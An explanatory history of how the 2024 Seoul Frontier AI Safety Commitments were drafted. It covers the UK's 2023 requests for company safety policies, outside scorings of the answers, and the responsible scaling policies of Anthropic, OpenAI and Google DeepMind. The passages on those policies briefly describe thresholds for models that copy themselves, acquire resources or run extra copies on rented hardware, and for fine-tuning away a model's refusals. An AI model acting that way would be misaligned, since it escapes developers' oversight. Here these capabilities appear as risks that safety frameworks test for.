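# How the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments Were Negotiated and Drafted

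## What are the Seoul commitments, and how can their drafting be studied?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises by companies that build highly capable AI models. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed initially: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nine are American, and the rest come from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The central promise is to publish a safety framework, a document in which a company says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most advanced AI.

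The promises have no legal force. The signatories call them "voluntary commitments", and the text contains no penalties or inspections. For *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Computer Weekly asked the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". The question was reasonable because four developers had agreed at the previous summit to let the government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) test their models before release, and Politico had reported in late April that three of them had yet to give that access. A year later the government still relied on persuasion. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to a parliamentary question, the DSIT minister Clark wrote that signatories were expected to "stand by their agreements"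 and mentioned continuing talks between AISI and the major developers.

On 7 February 2025 the UK government added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai to the list of signatories, the news service MLex (2025) reported that day. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them among the twenty signatories.

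The summit schedule set the deadline for those frameworks. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, participants decided there to meet every six months, first in South Korea and then in France. The Seoul meeting, on 21 and 22 May 2024, was a smaller "mini summit". President Yoon Suk Yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a video session of leaders on the first day, and ministers met in person on the second. The companies promised their frameworks by "the upcoming AI Summit in France", which the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), dated only to early 2025.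 France held that summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, so the companies had a little under nine months.

Governments agreed on separate documents at Seoul, to which the companies are not parties. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the main one, in which the leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their cooperation on AI. An annex and a ministerial statement accompanied it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that China did not sign the declaration. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai did, however, sign the Seoul commitments.

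### How the text is laid out

The text is roughly a thousand words long. In the opening passage, the companies commit to developing and deploying their frontier AI responsibly, and to demonstrating this by publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks". They add that their approaches may evolve with the science, and that they will explain any changes publicly.

The commitments then list eight practices that the companies describe as current best practice and affirm they will implement. The first is red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack a model to find how it can fail or do harm. The companies also promise to work toward sharing information, to protect unreleased models against hackers and disloyal staff, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. The remaining practices are publicly reporting what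 a model can and cannot do, researching risks to society, and using frontier AI to address the world's greatest problems.

The main body has three outcomes, which the drafters divided into eight paragraphs with Roman numerals.

| Outcome | Paragraph | What the companies undertake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Managing risk | I | To assess the risks of their frontier AI across its life, including before deployment |
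| | II | To set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable, and to check how close each model comes to them |
| | III | To explain how they will choose and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | To set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it at all |
| | V | To keep investing in their ability to do all of this, and to contribute to emerging standards |
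| 2. Accountability | VI | To honour I to V through internal governance, with roles and resources to match |
| 3. Transparency | VII | To be open with the public about how they implement I to VI, within limits, and to share more with trusted bodies such as governments |
| | VIII | To explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it |

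The text also has explanatory notes, in which the companies define frontier AI and "home government" (the government of the country where a company has its headquarters) and list the kinds of measure they may use to build a threshold. None of the notes covers "safety framework" or "severe risks", although the opening promise depends on both terms.

### The terms

The signatories define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can handle many different kinds of task and whose abilities equal or surpass those "present in the most advanced models". A model is the trained program itself, while a system is the product around it, including its filters, tools and interface. The British government had used almost the same definition in October 2023 in its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, prepared for Bletchley. The Seoul version adds "or systems"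 and drops "today's" before "most advanced models".

This definition is relative. It sets no test score or amount of computing power, so the set of models it covers changes as the field advances, and a model at the frontier in May 2024 can fall outside it two years later. The companies also limited every reference to models and systems in the text to frontier ones. Read literally, the text gives a signatory whose best model is well behind the leaders nothing to assess. The US government had used a different threshold in the eight voluntary pledges it obtained from AI companies in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applies the pledges about particular models only to generative models more powerful overall than those already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

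A threshold is the point at which a severe risk counts as intolerable unless the company adequately mitigates it. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an example from Google's framework, in which a model reaches the first level for cyber risk when it could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. A mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk, such as training the model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack or monitoring accounts for signs of one. Under the Seoul text, a company that reaches a threshold should go ahead only if it judges that the risk remaining after mitigation will stay below that threshold.

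Some mitigations protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and can often remove its safeguards. Companies therefore promised, in the pledges the White House obtained, to limit access to unreleased weights to staff whose jobs require it and to watch for insider threats. The Seoul text likewise covers only unreleased weights. Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute, both signatories, publish the weights of some of their models, and a promise to guard weights no longer applies once anyone can download them.

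According to METR, companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, before Seoul. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. People in the field also use "responsible scaling policy" for any company policy that requires stronger safeguards, or a halt, if testing finds dangerous capabilities. The commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum summarized the Seoul commitments as a promise to write such policies. At the time of signing, its author could find high-level thresholds at only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so for most of the sixteen signatories the promise meant writing something new.

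### The evidence about the drafting

No drafts of the Seoul text or full accounts by participants in the talks appear to be public. Researchers have to reconstruct the drafting from the final text, government statements about it, earlier documents that resemble it, and fragmentary testimony. These sources differ widely in what they can establish.

The final text of the commitments is available from two sources. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official publication page, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from a public archive of AI policy documents, preserves a copy taken in September 2024, when the list of companies still had sixteen names. Neither source identifies who proposed which clause, and the official page has no information on drafting or consultation. By contrast, when the UK government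 published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* in October 2023, setting out nine areas of safety practice for AI companies, officials wrote on its publication page that they had collaborated with research institutes, academics, companies and civil society throughout its development. Officials may have consulted others on the Seoul commitments too, but evidence of that has to come from elsewhere.

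Government statements are good evidence for dates, names and official intentions, but weaker evidence for how the parties reached agreement, since officials wrote them to announce a success. In its press release of 21 May, the UK government claimed that the two hosts had "secured commitment" from the companies. In the same release, Lee Jong Ho, the Korean science minister, described the commitments as "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the two governments. The first wording suggests that governments obtained promises from the companies, while the second suggests that the companies produced the text with government help. Both could be loosely true, and neither establishes who drafted the text. The release is more useful for tracing the commitments' origins, because in it the government explicitly claimed that they build on the agreements at Bletchley, the US voluntary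 commitments and the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries had drawn up for AI developers.

The same release carries many endorsements, which are the closest thing to testimony from the companies. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, welcomed the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science", which matches the passage that lets companies change their approaches over time. This doesn't show that OpenAI asked for that passage, because a company can welcome a clause that somebody else wrote, and press officers choose such quotations after the text is final.

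Some people outside the companies may have witnessed the drafting. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation then based in Oxford, lent staff to DSIT and AISI during 2024 and attended the Seoul summit, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The report's chapter on policy work describes advice GovAI later gave companies on fulfilling the commitments, but does not claim that GovAI helped write them. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a later scholarly work, says the commitments draw inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is plausible, but the passage relies on the published frameworks and cites no participant or draft.

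The main remaining method is to compare the commitments with older documents. A run of identical words is strong evidence that a drafter had the older text, or another text that repeated it, while a shared idea is much weaker evidence. For example, the UK government's October 2023 paper included risk thresholds fixed in advance among its practices, and companies were writing thresholds into their own policies in the same months, so the Seoul paragraph on thresholds could come from either source or both.

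A comparison also turns up differences, and documented changes should be distinguished from inferred concessions. A change in the Seoul text is documented when two dated versions differ, or when someone who was present describes the change. The list of signatories meets this standard. The archived copy has sixteen names, the log on the official page records an addition on 7 February 2025, and a news report from that day identifies the newcomers. No comparable evidence is available for changes to paragraphs I to VIII before publication. An inferred concession is a loosening that a reader suspects because the Seoul wording is softer than that of an earlier document, with no draft or witness to confirm it. A company may have objected to a firmer version. It may also be that no firmer version was ever proposed, or that officials preferred the softer wording themselves because they had to accommodate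 sixteen very different companies.

Some of the soft wording in the Seoul text is older than the negotiation. The text's best practices include a promise "to work toward information sharing", which doesn't specify what the companies will share, with whom, or by when. The second of the pledges that the White House published in July 2023, ten months before the summit, already begins "Work toward information sharing among companies and governments", so the hedge isn't evidence that companies in Seoul bargained a duty to share down to a duty to try. The White House pledge also specified subjects, such as dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and committed the companies to set up or join a forum for sharing information. The Seoul text leaves out those details, perhaps because somebody wanted them removed, or perhaps only because the drafters were condensing eight pledges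 into one sentence.

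## What did the UK ask AI companies for before the Bletchley summit?

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the minister in charge of DSIT, wrote to leading AI companies and asked them to set out their safety policies ahead of the Bletchley summit, though the exact day is unclear. In a written statement of 19 September, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), Donelan reported that formal engagement with countries and AI companies had begun on 4 September. One of the five summit objectives she listed concerned the safety measures that individual organisations should take, but she did not mention a letter. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* dates the company's answer to 5 October, so Anthropic had at most five weeks to reply.

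The UK government's summit website, *Policy Updates*, links to the companies' answers but not to the letter, so readers have to infer its contents from the replies. Google DeepMind (2023) referred to "the questions in your letter" and wrote that Donelan had asked about seven areas, whereas Anthropic and the government both counted nine. DeepMind may have grouped the areas differently, since its answer covers all nine subjects and puts two of them under one heading. DeepMind and OpenAI (2023) both used the heading "Post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse", where the government's published list has "preventing and monitoring model misuse". The two companies are unlikely to have chosen the same words independently, so the phrase probably comes from the letter. If so, officials retitled some of the areas before publishing them.

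Six companies published their answers on 27 October: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The UK government's press release that day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and an LBC report from the same morning, *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023), both list these six. Four days later, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI smarter than humans, named seven in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). The seventh was Inflection, a start-up building a personal AI companion, which Soares called "a late addition to the list".

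Inflection did publish an answer, after the press release of 27 October and before the summit opened. Matthew Gray, who had helped Soares with the post, quoted from the answer in the first hour of 1 November, in a comment under Soares's copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum (So8res 2023). The UK government's page of company policies now includes all seven. Officials may have asked Inflection later than the others, or the company may have been slower to answer, but nothing suggests that it refused.

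### The nine areas

Along with the six answers, the government published the Emerging Processes paper, its own guide to practices in the nine areas.

| Area | What officials had in mind |
|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Deciding in advance how much risk is too much, and what the company will do as its models become more capable |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Testing models for dangerous capabilities, loss of control, harms to society and weak security, with outsiders doing some of the testing |
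| Model reporting and information sharing | Telling governments, other developers, users and the public about models, risks and incidents, with different details for each audience |
| Security controls including securing model weights | Protecting models, and the computers and suppliers behind them, against theft and leaks |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Giving outsiders a clear way to report flaws, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards |
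| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Developing watermarks, databases of outputs and other ways to recognise what a model has produced |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Doing safety research, sharing the findings and working with outside researchers |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Watching for harmful use after release, limiting it and preparing for the worst cases |
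| Data input controls and audits | Checking training data and removing material likely to give a model dangerous capabilities |

The UK government wrote in the paper that many leading companies had already committed in July 2023 to six of these areas, from model evaluations to research on risks. Officials added misuse and training data because risk management would "likely require further measures". To carry out capability scaling, a company needs the tests from one area and the security measures from another.

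Even on topics the companies had already made pledges about, UK officials went into far more detail than those pledges had. They recommended that outside evaluators get enough time, permission to fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) and access to versions without safeguards. They also proposed that developers describe a new model to the government before training it and explain why the training run would not pose an unacceptable risk.

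The UK government stated that the paper "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted", and called it a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies. Some developers already used some of the practices. Academics and civil society groups were still discussing others, and officials warned that a few might prove technically infeasible or undesirable. The government wanted the paper to inform companies' own policies, help outsiders compare those policies, and inform the discussion at Bletchley about what individual developers might do.

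Officials did not keep entirely to that modest purpose. In the same paper, they offered readers a guide to "what good policy might look like". In the UK government's press release, Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for British computing, welcomed the practices, saying they set "a new bar for research and development". A menu of good policies can easily become a standard, and within days outside reviewers were marking the companies against this one.

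### Responsible capability scaling, practice by practice

The paper's capability-scaling chapter is the closest to the Seoul commitments, since it describes the kind of policy that the companies later promised to write. It lists seven practices. The UK government phrased their headings as instructions ("conduct", "pre-specify", "commit") but softened many of the details with "may" or "could".

The UK asked companies to conduct "thorough risk assessments before developing and deploying new models", to repeat them as appropriate over a model's life, and to monitor continually. Officials wanted the assessments to cover all plausible and consequential risks, including severe but unlikely ones, to account for how unreliable risk predictions are, and to consider the model's benefits. Assessment was to begin before training because a dangerous model can do harm even if its developer never releases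 it, for instance if someone steals it. A company might need a new assessment when it fine-tunes a model or connects it to new tools.

Under the second heading, the UK asked companies to pre-specify thresholds "that limit the level of risk accepted". A threshold in this chapter is a risk-assessment result that triggers a particular protective action. To set one, a company would start with an outcome it wants to avoid, such as a significant rise in the risk of cyberattacks or fraud, and link it to capabilities a model might show. It would then choose observations specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether the model had reached the threshold.

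Officials conceded that the science of testing was not advanced enough to detect every risk this way, and suggested that companies also use expert forecasts and unexpected findings. They recommended cautious thresholds, with lower ones as a buffer, so that a developer would not pass the dangerous level before putting protections in place. Because a developer's thresholds often concern risks to people outside the company, officials proposed that companies might publish them and set them "in consultation with relevant external stakeholders", including governments.

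For each threshold, the company commits in advance to "only proceed with certain development or deployment steps if specific mitigations are in place". After applying those mitigations, it assesses the residual risk, because measures chosen beforehand may turn out to be too weak. One possible criterion for accepting that risk is that the company has reduced it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". The company also informs the relevant government authorities when a model meets a threshold, and again after the residual risk assessment but before deployment.

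The fourth practice is to fit mitigations to the stage of a model's use or release. The stages run from continued training, through internal use and public access, to irreversible steps such as publishing the weights. Officials advised companies to try small or reversible releases first, so that they could notice harm in time to contain it. They added that some models may be dangerous merely to possess if the developer can't secure them.

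The UK's wording on pausing is weaker than many summaries of it. It asks companies to "make preparations to pause development and/or deployment" in case a model reaches a threshold without the agreed mitigations. These preparations include warning customers that they may lose access and making contingency plans. On its own, this asks a company only to be able to stop, but combined with the promise to proceed only when the mitigations are in place, it amounts to a conditional halt. The UK government's press release described the practice more directly, as setting out in advance the level of dangerous capability at which a developer would slow or pause its work. Officials wrote about interrupting work until protections are ready, and did not discuss abandoning a model altogether.

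The UK asked companies to share details of their risk assessment process and mitigations with "relevant government authorities and other AI companies", and to update them regularly. The details could include the types of test, the kinds of expertise involved, the teams responsible and the role of third parties. Officials made allowance for commercially sensitive information. They asked companies only to "consider publicising high-level summaries" for the public.

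The last practice combines "robust internal accountability and governance mechanisms" with "external verification". Internally, a company might have its board approve the scaling policy, name the individuals responsible for key decisions, and separate the roles of those who take risks from those who check them. Officials gave independent audits as an example of external verification, which should give outsiders more confidence that the company carries out its policy as intended. The officials did not specify who would do the verifying or what access the verifiers would need.

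### What the companies answered

Anthropic had replied three weeks before this chapter came out, so it could not have been responding to the published text. But officials had consulted companies while preparing the paper and may have shown them drafts.

Of the six companies that published on 27 October, only Anthropic had a finished scaling policy, which it had released on 19 September. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlighted the company's commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outstrips its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Those procedures depend on a series of AI Safety Levels. Anthropic placed its models at the time at the second level, where a model shows early signs of dangerous capabilities but gives no useful help beyond, say, a search engine. The third level covers models that substantially increase the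 risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. Anthropic had not yet defined the fourth. The policy was narrower than the government's chapter because it covered only catastrophic risks, not harms such as ordinary fraud.

OpenAI described a policy it had not yet written, which it called a Risk-Informed Development Policy. It said the policy would cover tests of dangerous capabilities, "a spectrum of protective actions" and a governance structure. In an archived later version of the answer, OpenAI calls the same policy its Preparedness Framework, but the original wording survives in a footnote by MIRI. In both versions, OpenAI said it avoided the term "responsible scaling policy" because capabilities can jump without any increase in scale, for example through better algorithms, and it wanted a policy that would cover such cases.

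OpenAI cited its joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft as evidence of existing practice. The board had to approve any model above a certain capability threshold before either company could deploy it, and GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. The board had no say over whether to train a model, whereas the government's chapter covered decisions about development as well as deployment.

Google DeepMind described its current reviews, in which an internal council of senior leaders recommends whether a project should proceed. It then outlined a scheme for future models. Before training, staff would assign a model to a risk category by comparing its projected performance with that of similar models, allowing a margin for error. They would check during training that the model was not greatly exceeding the prediction, and afterwards apply the mitigations for its category. Anyone wanting to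 relax those mitigations would have to go to an expert committee. The scheme has a similar structure to the British chapter and is in some ways more concrete. But DeepMind presented it as one approach it was "exploring" and described the mitigations as "recommended", which is much weaker than committing to proceed only if they are in place.

Meta's answer relied on what the company had already done. Meta explained how it builds models mainly by describing the release of Llama 2, whose weights it had made available for download. It had tested whether that model would help with crime, produce hateful content or give unqualified advice. It had also run specific tests on weapons and called the findings "marginal". Meta set no threshold for future models and gave no condition under which it would pause. For frontier AI it pointed to the White House commitments, and it repeated nearly the same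 passage about them under information sharing, vulnerabilities and security. Meta also defended open release, arguing that it lets many outside contributors find risks, but accepted that open licences don't suit every model.

### How outsiders judged the answers

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published the most systematic assessment, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of fifteen AI academics, regulation experts and technical researchers. They divided the Emerging Processes paper into 42 practices and gave each company 2 points where its answer met a practice, 1 where it "maybe" did and 0 where it did not. At least two people assigned and checked each score. They then converted each company's total, out of a maximum of 84, into a percentage.

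| Company | Score | Where the reviewers mainly took off points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Training data: it seemed to take the question as one about users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling: policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Capability scaling: it referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Capability scaling: policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting and information sharing |
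| Meta | 48% | Securing model weights, and monitoring misuse |

The ranking is more informative than the percentages. Since a "maybe" earns half marks, a company that was vague on every practice would still score 50%, and Anthropic's score of 82% doesn't mean that it met 82% of the practices. The reviewers treated all 42 practices as equally important, so a commitment to safety research counted as much as a commitment to set thresholds. Every company satisfied the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took as a sign that officials had worded it too loosely. The reviewers called their work a rapid review and invited criticism.

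In their comments on capability scaling, the reviewers made publication of scaling policies "a particular priority". Seven months later, that became the central promise at Seoul, though no source connects the two.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports much lower scores than the 2023 figures. It applies 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to twelve company frameworks. Scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Because the criteria and the documents both differ from those used in 2023, the lower scores don't mean that companies got worse. They do suggest that the 2023 figures depended heavily on the criteria used, which officials had drawn partly from what companies were already doing.

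Even Anthropic's policy, the highest-ranked answer, fell short of the British government's guidance. In *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) compared the two and called for verifiable risk thresholds, a clear statement of when the company would alert governments, and outside scrutiny of both its testing methods and its results. The policy mentioned contact with governments only as part of its response to a bad actor scaling dangerously fast.

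The think tank also proposed a way to make thresholds verifiable. Other industries limit the yearly frequency of accidents that kill many people. For events with at least 1,000 deaths, which was Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe, IAPS found maximum tolerances between one in ten thousand and one in ten billion a year. It suggested that AI companies derive their thresholds from such figures. The figures span six orders of magnitude, but they are absolute limits, whereas Anthropic measured the added risk against what people could do without AI.

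Soares objected to the request itself. He called most of the nine items "fine asks", but he saw no responsible way to scale frontier AI at the time and thought even the most conscientious developers gave only vague conditions for stopping. In MIRI's post, he argued that asking for written policies was useful but much less important than measures only governments could take, such as limiting computing power, monitoring chips and planning what to do if tests show that developers can't proceed safely. He wanted panels of independent actuaries to estimate the risk from each company, because he thought companies' behavior mattered rather than what they wrote to a ministry. He would have given every company's answers an F, though he ranked Anthropic's and OpenAI's highest and Meta's lowest.

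Much of this depends on Soares's belief that progress toward smarter-than-human AI should stop indefinitely, which the British government did not share, but his point about independent assessment does not. Officials had included external verification and outside testing among the practices in their paper, but the September exercise consisted of companies describing themselves. Such documents therefore contain little to evaluate, Gray wrote in the same post, unless a company "fights the brief" or gives an obviously bad answer. He added that a reader learns hardly anything from knowing that one company pays up to $15,000 for a reported flaw and another up to $20,000.

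### What officials could carry over to Seoul

Ministers considered the exercise a success. "We secured the publication of the main AI companies' safety policies," Donelan told the House of Commons on 9 November, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). She added that she had been advocating responsible capability scaling, which she compared to a smoke alarm for developers. A written statement after the summit, published by UK Parliament, made the milder claim that Britain had worked with companies and encouraged them to publish. Almost seven months before Seoul, DSIT also had a detailed vocabulary for such policies, in a government document that explained thresholds, mitigations and residual risk.

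In October 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) still used the British phrase, writing that its new Frontier Safety Framework broadly "follows the approach of responsible capability scaling" and grouping it with the Anthropic and OpenAI policies. The phrase served as a common name for documents that each company had given a different name. The Seoul text does not use it, and the companies instead promise a "safety framework". That term avoids OpenAI's objection to the word "scaling", though no evidence shows that anyone chose it for this reason.

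Through the exercise, DSIT also corresponded with seven developers on the subject of the later commitments. All seven were among the first sixteen signatories at Seoul. According to the UK government's October press release, the new AI Safety Institute and the government's AI policy team would together continue the conversation about safety policies.

Officials may also have concluded that companies will publish safety documents if a government asks for them by the date of a summit. This is an inference, and no official appears to have given it as a reason for the Seoul design. The evidence for it was also limited. Seven companies had described their practices on request, but most had no finished scaling policy, which is what the governments asked for at Seoul.

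## What did the text take from responsible scaling policies?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the sixteen signatories, already had finished scaling policies when they signed at Seoul. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, wrote Google's policy. METR, which was called ARC Evals in 2023, had worked out much of the reasoning that the three policies share.

A responsible scaling policy is a set of conditional promises. METR's web page *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (26 September 2023) defines it as a statement of how capable a model the developer can safely handle with its current safeguards, and the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous until those safeguards improve.

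The developer begins by naming a dangerous capability. One of METR's examples is the ability to guide a would-be terrorist through the biology needed for a weapon. The developer then chooses tests that would reveal the capability, or early signs of it, and repeats them as its models improve. It also decides in advance which safeguards the capability would require. For this example, METR suggested ensuring that nobody inside or outside the company can get the model to help with such a weapon, and that security is good enough to stop any malicious actor from stealing the weights.

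If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer stops deploying the model or building more like it, depending on which safeguard is missing. A developer that can't prevent misuse would not deploy the model, even to its own staff. One that can't protect the weights would secure them as well as possible and build no further models with that capability until its security was adequate. For more extreme capabilities, such as automating AI research, METR thought adequate safeguards might need scientific advances that could take a long time, and that a policy might commit the company to pause indefinitely until those advances were made.

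METR hoped responsible scaling policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. Neither group has to accept the other's forecast, because work stops only if tests find warning signs. This requires accurate tests, and METR conceded that the science was very new and that tests might miss warning signs or constantly raise false alarms.

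METR intended responsible scaling policies as a first step that cautious companies could take on their own, and said it had not designed them for policymakers. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not want them to replace regulation. It reworded that passage in October 2023, after readers worried that it was offering a substitute for laws. At Seoul, two governments announced voluntary commitments by sixteen companies, based on much the same reasoning.

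METR credited Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, with much of the idea's content and design. Anthropic (2023) had published the first such policy a week before METR's page and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". The company wrote that its commitments followed the spirit of the framework Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and of emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US.

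### How the three companies set their thresholds

Only the versions of the three companies' policies that existed in May 2024 are relevant to the drafting. All three have since been revised. OpenAI replaced its beta version in April 2025, and later versions of the other two include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

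Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A model reached the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic defined low-level autonomy as early signs that a model could copy and sustain itself without human help, measured by 50% success on a list of tasks. Capabilities counted even if they emerged only after further training, as long as that training cost less than 1% as much as the original. Anthropic reasoned that a thief could train a model to stop refusing harmful requests for less than that, so a model that refused them could still reach the third level.

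OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act autonomously. Each had four levels, from low to critical. For weapons, a model was "medium" if it meaningfully helped existing experts create a known threat, "high" if it did the same for someone who had taken an introductory biology course, and "critical" if it did the same for anyone. OpenAI gave a rationale beside each level but called its estimates "speculative".

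Every model received two scores in each category, one without safeguards and one with them. The first determined how strictly OpenAI had to protect the model against theft, and the second determined whether OpenAI could release the model or develop it further.

Google DeepMind (2024) published its framework on 17 May, four days before the Seoul announcement. The company called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To find them, staff traced the main ways a model could cause severe harm in a given field, then worked out the minimum abilities it would need. The framework listed seven levels across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model would reach the autonomy level, for example, if it could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. The company was considering adding levels for chemical, radiological and nuclear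 weapons in a later version.

The companies also said how often they would test their models. They measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. OpenAI promised new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, Anthropic promised them after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed to run them after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set three-month testing intervals to catch improvements made after the main training run.

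Anthropic explained how the interval between its tests was supposed to keep a model from reaching a dangerous capability undetected. It designed the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute needed for that capability. If a model fell just short of the trigger at one test, its effective compute could grow at most fourfold before the next, which would still leave it short of the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5. The calculation assumes that the tests draw out nearly everything a model can do. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities.

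### What each company promised about stopping

Anthropic had the most detailed procedure. If a model triggered a test and security measures for the next level were not in place, the company would pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, staff would write a better one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights immediately, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

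Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But it could imagine loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. METR had proposed a broader exception, under which a developer might continue if it thought other companies' work unacceptably dangerous, had run out of other ways to prevent it, and openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

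OpenAI set two limits instead of a procedure for pausing. It could release a model only if the model's score with safeguards was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. A model that remained at "high" could therefore be developed further but not released, although OpenAI noted that releasing it only to trusted parties might count as a safeguard. Research to make a model safer could continue even at "critical". The company described pausing as a "last resort (but potentially necessary)". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose, would make the final decision, and the board could reverse it.

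Google DeepMind's promise was the weakest of the three. If a model triggered its tests before suitable safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or deployment "or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test. Either response was meant to keep models from reaching a critical level without adequate security, and from being deployed at that level without adequate safeguards. The company had drawn up separate scales of security and deployment measures, but had not yet decided which measures each capability required.

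Google DeepMind called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025, so one of the three policies was not fully in operation when Google signed at Seoul. Signatories had to publish their frameworks by the French summit, which was also due in early 2025, though no source connects the two dates. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, the company planned to discuss the framework at the Seoul summit the following week.

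### How the policies match paragraphs I to IV

METR listed five components of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The first four correspond closely to the first four Seoul paragraphs, though in a different order. Accountability, which for METR included outside criticism and checks on whether the company keeps its promises, corresponds to paragraphs VI to VIII.

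| Seoul paragraph | METR's component | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks across the model's life | Evaluation | Tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Tests before, during and after training, including when effective compute more than doubles | Aims to test at every sixfold rise and every three months of fine-tuning |
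| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check how close models are | Limits | Capabilities that define each safety level | Four levels in each of four risk categories | Seven Critical Capability Levels |
| III. Explain how mitigations will keep risk within the thresholds | Protections | Specified security and deployment measures for the third level | Security set by the score without safeguards, and other measures to bring that score down | Two scales of measures, not yet matched to capabilities |
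| IV. Set out what happens at a threshold, up to not developing or deploying | Response | Pause training until the next level's measures are in place | No release above "medium", no further development above "high" | Put work on hold, or add protocols |

METR made a similar comparison in August 2024, quoting the first four paragraphs and finding that all three companies' policies included the elements in them. METR originated the idea and so had some interest in seeing it in an international text, but readers can check its comparison against the excerpts it reproduced. The comparison shows that the three companies could meet these paragraphs largely with what they had already written, but it doesn't establish whether the drafters worked from those policies.

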